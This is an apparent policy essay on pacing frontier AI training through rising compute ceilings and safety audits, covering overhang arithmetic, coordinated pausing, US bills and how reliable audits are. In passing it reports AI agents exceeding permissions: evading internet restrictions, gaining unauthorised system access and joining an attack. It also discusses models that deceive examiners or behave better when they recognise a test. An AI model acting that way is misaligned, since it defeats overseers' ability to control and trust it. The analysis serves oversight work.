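If efficiency triples every year, a fixed FLOP ceiling still lets effective compute triple each year. A ceiling that doubles every year lets effective compute grow sixfold, which is more than the fivefold growth in raw compute that the schedule was meant to slow. To limit the growth in effective compute to twofold a year, the ceiling would have to fall by a third each year. A ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would then fall to about 3 × 10²⁵ after three years.

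Estimates of a, the yearly factor of algorithmic progress, vary so widely that experts could disagree about whether the ceiling should rise or fall. To hold the growth of effective compute to twofold a year, the ceiling could rise by 25% a year at Gundlach's estimate of 1.6-fold progress, but would have to fall by 80% a year at Ho's best guess of tenfold.

If the ceiling falls by a third each year while capacity grows fivefold, the gap between them grows 7.5-fold a year and reaches 56-fold after two years, more than twice the gap under a fixed ceiling. A government can therefore use a single ceiling to offset better methods or to keep the FLOP gap small, but not both.

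*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It lists past innovations and estimates how many of them developers could still have made under various limits. The limits that might slow progress are 10 to 100 times lower than the compute and hardware used to train frontier models in 2025.

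The law therefore needs its own correction for discoveries that reduce the compute needed for a given result. Dalrymple would lower the thresholds for everyone after an important discovery, while Nardo would keep the ceiling and change how compute is counted. If a new method cut the compute needed for a given result to a quarter, each FLOP in a run that used it would count as four. Nardo's approach is fairer to a developer that doesn't know the method, but an inspector has to find out which methods each developer uses.

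Both corrections rely on someone noticing the discovery. A company that finds a better method has a strong reason to keep it secret, and an expert board may never see the many small improvements that add up over a year. Readers of Nardo's post suggested adjusting the ceiling according to models' scores on a basket of tests, much as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods. That would capture secret improvements too, if the regulator could test the models. But one of the readers pointed out that developers would then have a reason to seek progress in areas the basket left out.

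A limit on perplexity would make most of this correction automatic, but it would be hard to turn into a schedule. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself listed an unknown floor among the difficulties. Perplexity can't fall to 1, because some of any text is unpredictable. If models are already close to the floor, a small drop in perplexity could reflect a large gain in capability, so equal steps on the schedule wouldn't correspond to equal gains.

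### The critical-window argument

Calero makes the most developed case for a slow rise over a short pause. His argument has five premises:

1. Preparation becomes more useful as models approach dangerous abilities.
2. A limit should therefore aim to add useful time in the critical window, rather than as much delay as possible.
3. A short pause that ends before the window adds no time inside it.
4. Nobody can predict the start of the window well enough to time a pause.
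5. A limit that slows progress before the window and throughout it adds time there, even if nobody knows exactly where it begins.

He concludes that governments should use a limit they can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises at an adjustable rate.

The example from the previous section shows how much depends on the first premise. Its window covers training runs 100 to 1,000 times as large as today's largest, and developers would cross it in 17 months if training compute grew fivefold a year. If the ceiling let them reach the window at full speed and then doubled every year, they would need 40 months, so the limit would add 23 months inside the window. A two-year freeze today would add 24 months if developers made up none of the lost ground, but all of that time would come before the window.

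If a month inside the window is worth three months outside it, the rising ceiling gains nearly three times as much as the freeze. If all months are worth the same, the two gain about the same amount and the freeze is simpler. Calero accepts this, and lists a small difference in value between months inside and outside the window among the conditions that would favour a pause.

More time in the window can also do harm. Thieves have longer to steal the model's weights, and dangerous abilities may spread to more developers. Preparation at one level of capability brings diminishing returns, so researchers may eventually need a stronger model to learn anything new. This favours a rising ceiling over stopping inside the window, but the ideal rate of increase then depends on how the research is going.

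### Where the extra time falls

Nobody knows where the window lies, which is a bigger problem for a schedule than the fifth premise suggests. Lifland and colleagues are confident that aggressive slowing should begin around when AI can fully automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would become 125 times larger over those three years.

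If the government in the example waits for runs 100 times today's largest before slowing growth, but dangerous abilities appear at exactly that size, developers will have crossed the whole window at full speed. The government could protect against this by doubling the ceiling every year from today. That would delay dangerous models by 68 months, but 45 of those months would come before the window. If capacity somehow kept growing fivefold a year, it would be about 9,200 times the ceiling by the time the ceiling reached the dangerous size, compared with only 21 times if the slowdown began at the window.

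Lifland and colleagues raise a related objection to their own proposal to cap the share of compute that goes to research. They would want the cap to add more time at high capability levels than at low ones. But they write that a constant percentage adds most of its time at relatively low levels, because AI increasingly speeds up its own development. If three successive improvements would take 12, 6 and 3 months at full speed, a limit that doubled the time each one took would add a year at the weakest stage and only three months at the strongest.

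In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the feedback loop of AI improving AI by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to build a more lasting system. Their example company starts with 64% of its compute in capability research, so the cap would cut its research compute to less than a quarter of the original amount. If the company's total compute then grew fourfold a year, its research compute would return to about its original level after a year.

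A ceiling in FLOP has a similar problem because AI-assisted research also improves methods, so progress could speed up when the government most wanted to slow it. For example, if the ceiling doubled every year while yearly efficiency gains rose from 3-fold to 10-fold, permitted effective compute would go from growing 6-fold a year to growing 20-fold a year.

One remedy is a rate of rise that falls over time. A ceiling could triple in the first year, double in the second and rise by half in the third, making it nine times as high after three years. A constant rate would have to be 2.08-fold a year to reach the same level. Under the falling rate, the ceiling would take 12 months to rise from six to nine times its starting level, compared with less than 7 months under the constant rate. The falling rate seems clearly better if danger is probably a few years away. If danger is much closer, the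 falling rate is worse because it lets the ceiling rise faster in the first year.

### A schedule rises even if nothing has become safer

A scheduled ceiling rises whether or not anyone has learned to control the new models. A reader who replied to the LessWrong post on slowdowns objected to steady progress for this reason, and proposed halting until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the strongest current systems, allowing one step, and then halting again. A reader of Nardo's post made a similar point by comparing the idea to climate targets, which don't include a fixed temperature increase for each decade. Both objections lead towards ceilings that rise only when models pass tests.

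*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives this objection a formal basis. In its model, a company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Each AI system carries some risk of catastrophe each month. Safety knowledge reduces that risk, but nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces it.

Rules that fix shares of compute also fix the dates on which new capabilities arrive. If safety research turns out to be weak, the models still arrive on those dates and are more dangerous. Under a cap on monthly risk, development has to wait until safety research has reduced the risk enough. A schedule for training runs has the same weakness as fixed shares because its dates don't depend on safety either.

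Slowing down can increase the total risk in Gan's model. Each step to a stronger system adds risk, and so does each month that people use a dangerous one. A slower schedule has the same number of steps but more months of use, so the total risk rises if safety research achieves almost nothing in those extra months.

His numerical example uses the judgments of Lifland and colleagues, who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed. It covers the 18 months it would take to get from fully automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. By the end, a model without extra protection would pose 57 times the permitted monthly risk, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17 months.

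If a rival country would catch up after a year's delay, the company has 30 months in total. No schedule can meet that deadline and stay within the risk limit unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

A freeze followed by growth at the original speed comes close to this minimum. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops models as it would have, but a year later. Its compute quadruples during that year, so the original research programme needs only an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. If safety research is 69% as productive as assumed, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received over five years.

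That is nearly the opposite of Calero's advice, because all the extra time comes at the beginning. The two differ because they make different assumptions about early research. Gan's main result requires that safety knowledge from weak models applies fully to much stronger ones. If knowledge loses value as models change, or if research becomes more productive later, a later pause can be better, although it can't undo the risks people have already taken. Gan says the figures are judgments rather than measurements, so the 8% is much less informative than the comparison between early and late research.

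A schedule that works alongside safety rules can still be useful without proving that each larger model is safe. Leicht separates pacing from safety legislation. Someone could oppose strict requirements on developers and still want slower progress, to give legislators and people who defend computer systems time to react. He recommends preparing input limits, safety standards and speed limits, and combining them in sequence. Amodei's November outline for legislation likewise lists speed limits alongside risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

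### Daily or yearly steps

With Dalrymple's daily rise, a ceiling that doubles in a year goes up by about 0.19% a day, so developers gain almost nothing by waiting for a particular date. If the ceiling instead doubled in a single step each year, every leading developer could have a run ready for that day, and inspectors would then have to oversee all the largest runs at once.

Even if the ceiling rises daily, training runs grow in larger steps because developers don't train a record-sized model every day. If a company trains one every six months, its largest run still grows by 41% each time. The largest run worldwide grows in smaller steps only if companies start their runs on different dates.

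The law also has to say which day's limit applies to a training run. A ceiling that doubles every year rises by 21% during a 100-day run. If the last day's limit applied, a developer would plan for that higher limit, and a sudden cut in the ceiling could leave the developer with an illegal, half-finished model. Using the limit on the day the run starts is simpler and lets a developer know its allowance before committing any chips.

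Larger steps do have an advantage, because a year between rises gives a regulator time to study the models at one size before anyone trains larger ones, and to cancel the next rise if something has gone wrong. Quarterly steps of 19% seem a reasonable compromise. They are small enough to give developers little reason to rush, but far enough apart for a regular review.

Another LessWrong post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, proposes controlling the time between releases instead of their size. Each time a developer released a model, the required wait before its next release would grow by two weeks, until it reached perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. The post compares this with nuclear arms control. The New START treaty, for example, gave the United States and Russia seven years to meet its central limits.

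Release dates are public, so anyone could check whether developers kept to such an agreement. But the agreement would work slowly. If a company started with a release every six weeks, the interval would take nearly three years to reach 24 weeks. The rule also wouldn't limit training. As Stein-Perlman pointed out in his AI Impacts post, a developer that learns from training can keep learning to build stronger models while releasing nothing. The next release could therefore be a much bigger step than the last.

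### Who may change the rate

Under Dalrymple's rules, the thresholds rise unless a board votes to lower them. If the experts can't agree, development continues on schedule. A law could instead require approval for every rise, but then a deadlock would turn the schedule into a fixed ceiling with a growing overhang. Near dangerous capabilities, an unreviewed rise is probably worse than a few months of extra overhang, so the law could allow automatic rises at first and require approval above a certain size.

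Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, give a theoretical reason to let the rate change. In their model, society learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because it can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. They find that a speed limit that adapts to new information gives a guarantee that holds even if the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or what it wants. It is the only rule with such a guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later.

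Their own example shows how quickly the evidence can change. In June 2026, the 2023 call for a pause seemed premature to them, because more powerful systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. In July, OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator who in June had fixed the rate for several years would have wanted to reconsider it within weeks.

Legislatures rarely move that fast. Calero suggests automatic triggers, such as a test result that tightens the limit without a vote. He also suggests publishing a path in advance that applies unless an official overrides it. Triggers are quick and hard to lobby against. An expert board can handle surprises better, but companies will pressure its members, and each decision may be worth billions of dollars to those companies.

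The law could reasonably treat increases and cuts differently. A cut has to take effect quickly if it responds to danger. A large increase recreates the jump that the schedule was meant to prevent, so the law could limit any increase to, say, a doubling within six months and require public notice. But such a limit would make the schedule less attractive to a government that worries about a foreign rival. The LessWrong post on arms control describes the option to speed up again as a main attraction of a gradual slowdown, because participants could respond if an outsider raced ahead.

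Another question is whether to create such powers before anyone needs them. Calero thinks a weak limit might be easier to pass early and tighten later, but he worries that a government with the authority to slow AI might use it even when another tool would work better. Lifland and colleagues favour an immediate trial of moderate limits, because regulators would gain experience before they had to act quickly. A schedule suits such a trial fairly well, because a ceiling that rises quickly builds up little overhang and a mistake in the first version would be relatively easy to correct.

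## Auditing large training runs with safety evaluations

An audit rule makes permission to train depend on what an examiner finds in a particular model, whereas a schedule lets training runs grow as time passes. Whoever drafts an audit rule has to decide which runs need an audit, what the developer files beforehand, when examiners test the model, what counts as passing and who can stop the run.

### The threshold and the filed plan

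An audit threshold can be based on the training run or on the company. A threshold in FLOP is easy to check before training starts, but if backslashN's account of Anthropic's disclosure is right, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, used both compute and spending thresholds. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Only a "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also have needed an annual independent audit. Obernolte's office defends the spending test in *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act* as a way to spare smaller companies. The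 test covers a rich company's small, efficient models, but it misses a small company that trains one very capable model cheaply, such as by distillation.

A fixed FLOP threshold for audits covers more training runs every year as compute gets cheaper. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far would keep the number of audits steadier, but it would exempt increasingly powerful models.

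*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed testing models that come close to or exceed the average capabilities of the most capable existing models. Selecting models by capability tracks danger more closely than a FLOP count does, but nobody can apply this criterion with confidence until the model exists.

Developers also need to know where the threshold is. In August 2026, the Trump administration and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration doesn't plan to publish the thresholds or say which models they cover. A mandatory audit could hardly work with unpublished thresholds, because a smaller developer would commit its chips without knowing whether the law applied.

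A developer planning a run above the threshold would file a plan before training. The plan would state the expected FLOP, the data sources, the abilities the developer predicts from smaller models, and how it will secure the weights. It would also list the test dates and the results that would stop the run. An agency might only receive the plan, much as it received notifications under the 2023 executive order, or it might have to approve the plan before training could start. Requiring approval lets an examiner object before a dangerous model exists, but it is also the first point at which the process could delay the run.

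The plan should cover what happens if the run stops. Alaga and Schuett propose that developers choose in advance which other projects would use the idle chips, and that they avoid promising release dates. A company that has promised customers a model in March has a strong reason to dispute a bad test result in February.

### Tests during training and afterwards

The developer, an outside organisation or a government agency could run the tests, or they could divide the work. If an outside organisation writes the tests and the developer runs them, fewer outsiders see the model, but the developer controls the conditions. Alaga and Schuett mention having one developer examine another's model, an idea that found little support in a survey of experts.

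During training, examiners can test checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saves along the way. They could test after each doubling of compute, since each doubling lowers loss by about the same percentage, but a rule for long runs should add tests at shorter intervals towards the end. Without them, the last four tests in a 100-day run at constant speed would come on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100, and the model would go untested between days 50 and 100, when it is strongest.

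Training can continue while examiners test a copy, but if the tests take two weeks, the developer's model will by then have had two more weeks of training than the copy. Stopping for every test avoids this but leaves a huge cluster idle. A sensible compromise is to continue by default and stop when early results look worrying. Examiners also need to give each copy some post-training before they test it, since a half-trained model will otherwise look weaker than the one the developer will soon have.

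The finished model needs one set of tests before the company's own staff use it and another before release, because the dangers differ. Inside the company, the model may get access to source code, large amounts of compute and research on its successor, so examiners need to know whether it might sabotage that work or escape. After release, it has many more users, some of them malicious, so examiners need to know whether its safeguards withstand misuse. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions during a test inside the company, so an audit that began only at release would have come too late.

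Governments and companies bargain hard over how long examiners should have. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 gives national security agencies up to 30 days with a model before release. The original draft allowed up to 90 days, while companies pushed for 14, according to Aletihad (2026). Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that companies choose whether to take part in the review and that the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch.

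### What counts as passing, and who can stop the run

Alaga and Schuett say that defining failure is one of the most important and most difficult parts of their scheme. They want pauses to be rare because pausing is very intrusive, but a test that misses a dangerous model defeats the scheme's purpose. They leave the exact thresholds open.

A law must specify who bears the burden of proof, because this determines what happens after an inconclusive test. The run continues if an examiner must show that the model is dangerous, but stops if the developer must provide a convincing safety case. Putting the burden on the developer gives better protection when tests are weak. However, if nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for the strongest models, this requirement amounts to a ban on training them.

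An examiner who can halt a run on the spot provides the fastest protection. An agency that acts on the examiner's report takes longer but answers to elected officials, which matters when one decision can cost a company billions of dollars. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court, and that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

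If a judge suspends an examiner's order to stop a training run while the company appeals, a 100-day run can finish before the case does. But if the order stays in force and the case takes a year, one examiner's mistake will have imposed a year-long ceiling. A specialist panel that had to rule within two weeks would reduce both risks, and the company could still go to court afterwards.

The order also has to specify which activities must stop. Alaga and Schuett propose that the developer stop training and fine-tuning the model that failed, and stop developing similar models. The developer would also withhold the failed model from users, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether the developer should stop doing that research. Nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are already public, so they say that developers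 in the scheme should not publish the weights of frontier models.

While the run is stopped, the developer isolates the model, protects it from theft and tries to find out why it failed. The developer can then retrain the model to make it safer and submit it again.

A developer in a hurry might skip the tests. To make this harder, Alaga and Schuett suggest protected channels for employees who report missed tests, and an outside body with the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. If a law required the tests, a regulator could also impose fines.

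### Why a passed audit need not create an overhang

A developer that passes its audit may train at the largest scale it can. C then equals F in the overhang formula, so the overhang is log₁₀(1), or zero.

Audits still take time, which can make increases in run size less frequent and somewhat larger. If a developer starts a record-sized run every six months while its capacity grows fivefold a year, each run is about 2.2 times as large as the last. If an audit adds two months before the next run can start, the developer starts one every eight months, and each is about 2.9 times as large as the last. Average growth stays the same because each new run can use all the capacity available on the day it starts. The audits cause no delay if examiners can finish while the developer prepares its next run.

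### When an audit turns into a ceiling

A developer that fails an audit can't train past the size at which it failed until it fixes the problem. It is then under a fixed ceiling for an unknown length of time, while its chips and methods keep improving.

This uncertainty raises the expected jump. Suppose a repair is equally likely to take three months or two years. The average is 13.5 months, during which capacity grows 6.1-fold. But the actual jump will be either 1.5-fold or 25-fold, which averages 13-fold. Because capacity grows exponentially, the rare problem that takes a long time to fix accounts for most of the expected jump. A fault in a test environment may take days to fix, as OpenAI's did, while a model that deceives its examiners could take far longer.

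An audit has one advantage over an ordinary ceiling when the stop ends, because examiners would also watch the next run. If that run is 25 times the size of the failed one and takes 100 days at constant speed, it passes 5 times the failed run's size on day 20, which leaves examiners 80 days before it reaches 25 times. Without the stop, growth from 5 to 25 times would have taken a year. A partly trained large model differs from a finished medium-sized one, and 80 days of testing is a poor substitute for a year of public use, but it is better than no intermediate tests.

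A slow auditor can create an overhang even if every model is safe. If a single team takes an average of a month for each audit, it can complete 12 a year. When requests arrive at random and some audits take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before an audit begins:

average wait in years = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of requests a year and μ is the number of audits the team can complete a year. Developers wait one month on average with 6 requests a year, five months with 10, and eleven months with 11, even though the team could in principle handle them all. If a run can't begin until the team has approved its plan, the developer's capacity grows 4.4-fold during an eleven-month wait.

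So an audit office needs many spare staff, which will look wasteful to whoever sets its budget. It will also need more staff each year if the number of runs that exceed a fixed threshold keeps growing. Developers may also submit their plans at about the same time, for instance when a new generation of chips arrives, which would make the queue longer than the formula implies.

A deadline for the auditor limits the delay, but the law has to specify what happens if the auditor misses it. If the run may then go ahead, the overhang stays small, but a developer can benefit by sending the examiners more documents than they can review in time. If the run has to wait, the deadline does little to limit the delay. The law could let the run go ahead automatically only if the developer has answered every request for information on time. If the draft order's 90-day review had applied to training, capacity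 would have grown by about 49% during the wait, compared with 14% over 30 days and 6% over 14 days.

### Coordinated pausing

A developer that has to pause alone after failing an audit also loses ground to its rivals, which gives it a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities. Alaga and Schuett propose that when one developer's model fails, the others should pause work on similar models too. They describe this as an alternative to a general moratorium, since work stops only after someone finds a danger. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed with the underlying idea that laboratories should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

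They set out four versions. In the simplest, pausing is completely voluntary. A developer announces that its model has failed, and the others follow because of public pressure. This version could start immediately because no company has to sign anything. But a company can ignore the pressure or say that its own safeguards are good enough, as Anthropic did when OpenAI paused in August 2026.

Developers could instead agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions. If the agreement is a binding contract, a company that breaks it can be sued for damages. But antitrust law causes the most trouble for this kind of agreement. It restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, because companies can use them to keep prices high or block a rival. A sincere safety pause may look much like a cartel from outside, and companies could later misuse an agreement that began sincerely.

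A single auditor could test several companies' models. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor and agree to pause if any of the models failed. The auditor would notify the other developers of a failure, so competitors wouldn't need to exchange plans or technical secrets. Alaga and Schuett think that involving a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns. Others might remain, since every company would still have promised to stop when its rivals did.

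In the last version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they discover dangerous capabilities. This should remove most of the antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a statute isn't making a private deal with its competitors. The law also covers developers that would never volunteer. The drawback is that it has to be passed first. Congress could act more quickly by exempting safety agreements from antitrust rules, with a regulator supervising them to prevent abuse.

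All four versions depend on which models count as "similar", which Alaga and Schuett don't define. A narrow definition lets rivals continue with models that may have the same flaw. With a broad one, a single failed test can stop the whole field, so every leading developer builds up an overhang at once. A six-month pause would leave each of them with a gap of about 2.2-fold. A trailing company might even welcome failing a test if that also stopped the leaders. An auditor would have to confirm the danger before anyone else paused, and could then let each of the others resume once it showed that its models didn't share the danger.

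### Outside examiners at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to get brief access to a finished model. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested it for dangerous capabilities. The team, which later became METR, did the same for two early Claude models. It concluded that none of the versions it tested had these capabilities.

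Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now had much closer access, similar to that of employees, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

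These arrangements solve one of the harder practical problems of an audit by letting outsiders see how a company trains and uses its models before release. But the announced terms concern access and publication, so an examiner who finds something alarming still has to persuade the company to stop. Because METR works inside both companies, it also comes fairly close to the single auditor that Alaga and Schuett describe. The arrangements still lack a promise by each company to pause when the other's model fails, and a clause that lets METR tell each company about the other's failure.

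### The White House deadline

The other large developers now face a deadline to hire some kind of auditor. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

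The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published commitments by SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will set up its own safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. By the same day, each will announce how it plans to introduce technical controls, including ones that keep models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

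Oddly, the auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. Each company also chooses its own auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A bad report stops nothing unless the company decides to act on it, so the accord can't create an overhang, but it also offers little protection against a company that wants to go ahead anyway. The accord could still be useful preparation for a later law, because auditors would already be at work in all six companies.

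### The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts

Senator Adam Schiff argued in September for putting independent monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, he wrote that only legislation could require this of every company. He introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, the day of the White House announcement. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

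Both bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have independent organisations do the testing, and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain the main differences:

| | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) |
|---|---|---|
| What examiners test | Advanced AI models, for a licence | Advanced AI models, without binding federal safety standards |
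| When | Before release | Under an evaluation programme that the regulator sets up |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Who can block | The government, by refusing approval | The government, if it finds a model dangerous |
| Reach into training | Approval applies to release | The July version's title covers development as well as deployment |

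MONITOR puts the burden on the developer, which can't release a model without approval. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, though the June order gives officials no power to refuse. Under FRONTIER, the government would have to decide to act against a particular model. Without binding standards, it would also have more trouble defending that decision, because the company could say it had broken no rule. But FRONTIER is less likely to create a queue, because companies wouldn't have to wait for an examiner's approval.

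The government's ability to intervene before a model is finished matters most for the overhang. MONITOR's approval applies to release. In his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, Schiff promises oversight of the most dangerous AI "development", but a licence for release doesn't by itself stop anyone from training. A company could complete a run of any size, use the model for its own research and apply for approval afterwards.

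It is less clear whether FRONTIER would apply to training runs in progress. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, announced federal oversight of both "development and deployment" and included an emergency authority. But its audits were annual, so a 100-day run could begin and end between two of them. A power to block dangerous models applies to a run in progress only if the law counts a partly trained model as a model and gives someone a reason to inspect it. A filed training plan and tests at set points during the run would provide that reason.

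A law that can block only a model's release creates no overhang in training compute, since developers can keep training larger models. However, it creates a gap between the models a company has and those the public has seen. If the regulator refused one model for a year, the company could by then have a successor trained with five times the compute. If that successor were approved, users would face a jump in capability they had no chance to prepare for, and the company's staff would have worked with the intermediate models without any outside check. The rival SAFE AI Act would require approval before internal use, through government testing. This would bring examiners into the company before that gap opened, but would still let the developer make its own decisions about the training run.

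## How far an audit's verdict can be trusted

An audit law protects people only if examiners can tell dangerous models from safe ones. If they pass a dangerous model, the developer can carry on with it, and if they fail a safe one, the developer is held under a ceiling that protects nobody. With a stricter pass mark, fewer dangerous models usually pass but more safe ones fail.

### A worked example

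The following numbers are invented, to show how the errors combine. Suppose 10% of the training runs above an audit threshold would produce a dangerous model. The audit catches 80% of these and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 runs:

| | Fail the audit | Pass the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All runs | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

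Of the 830 runs that pass, 20 are dangerous. That rate of 2.4% is about a quarter of the 10% rate before the audit. But slightly more than half of the failures, 90 of 170, are false alarms. Each run also has a 2% chance of being dangerous and passing anyway, so over ten independent runs the chance that at least one dangerous model passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

These results depend on the share of runs that are dangerous, which will probably rise as models get stronger. If 1% of runs are dangerous, 93% of failed audits are false alarms. If half are dangerous, 18% of the runs that pass are dangerous. The same audit would therefore seem needlessly obstructive in its early years, and a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety later.

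Whether the audit is good enough depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than stopping a run. If it would be 20 times as bad, a regulator should stop any run with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous. Runs that pass the audit are below that limit and runs that fail have a 47% chance, so the regulator can follow the audit's verdict. If a catastrophe would be 100 times as bad, the limit is 1%, and even runs that pass exceed it. The regulator would then have to stop every run, and this audit could not replace a ceiling.

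Nobody knows the detection rate. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training faults into models and counting how many the examiners find. If the examiners found eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 44% to 97%. At the low end of that range, 6.5% of the runs that pass would be dangerous. Natural faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

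In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff found the fourth incident in August, when they came across those transcripts while gathering files for METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

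### Passing a model because it is weak

An examiner can pass a model because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or because there is good evidence that it wouldn't try or that safeguards would stop it. Recent reviews of Anthropic's models have relied mostly on the first reason.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that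 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

The review was relatively lightweight. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not yet have the closer access that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

METR had taken a similar position a year earlier in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because of their limited capabilities, but doubted that the tests would reveal some kinds of misaligned reasoning. Models have become far stronger since then, so limited capabilities are now a weaker reason for judging their risk to be low.

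It is also getting harder to show that a model is weak. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

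Anthropic had the same difficulty in February, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very low risk from automated research. The model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had also become too easy to measure further progress, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The post also says that Anthropic had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An auditor who assumed those filters worked would have passed the models throughout that time.

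More access helps auditors, but they still have to use judgment. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that the risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If the law required a training run to stop once a model crossed that threshold, a finding of "plausible" would not settle whether to stop. The law would have to specify how probable a crossing must be.

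Outsiders can't easily check such a judgment either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

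### Models that recognise a test

As it gets harder to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, examiners have to rely more on how it behaves. Their tests are useful only if the model behaves much the same way outside them. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because models that recognise a test may behave better during it.

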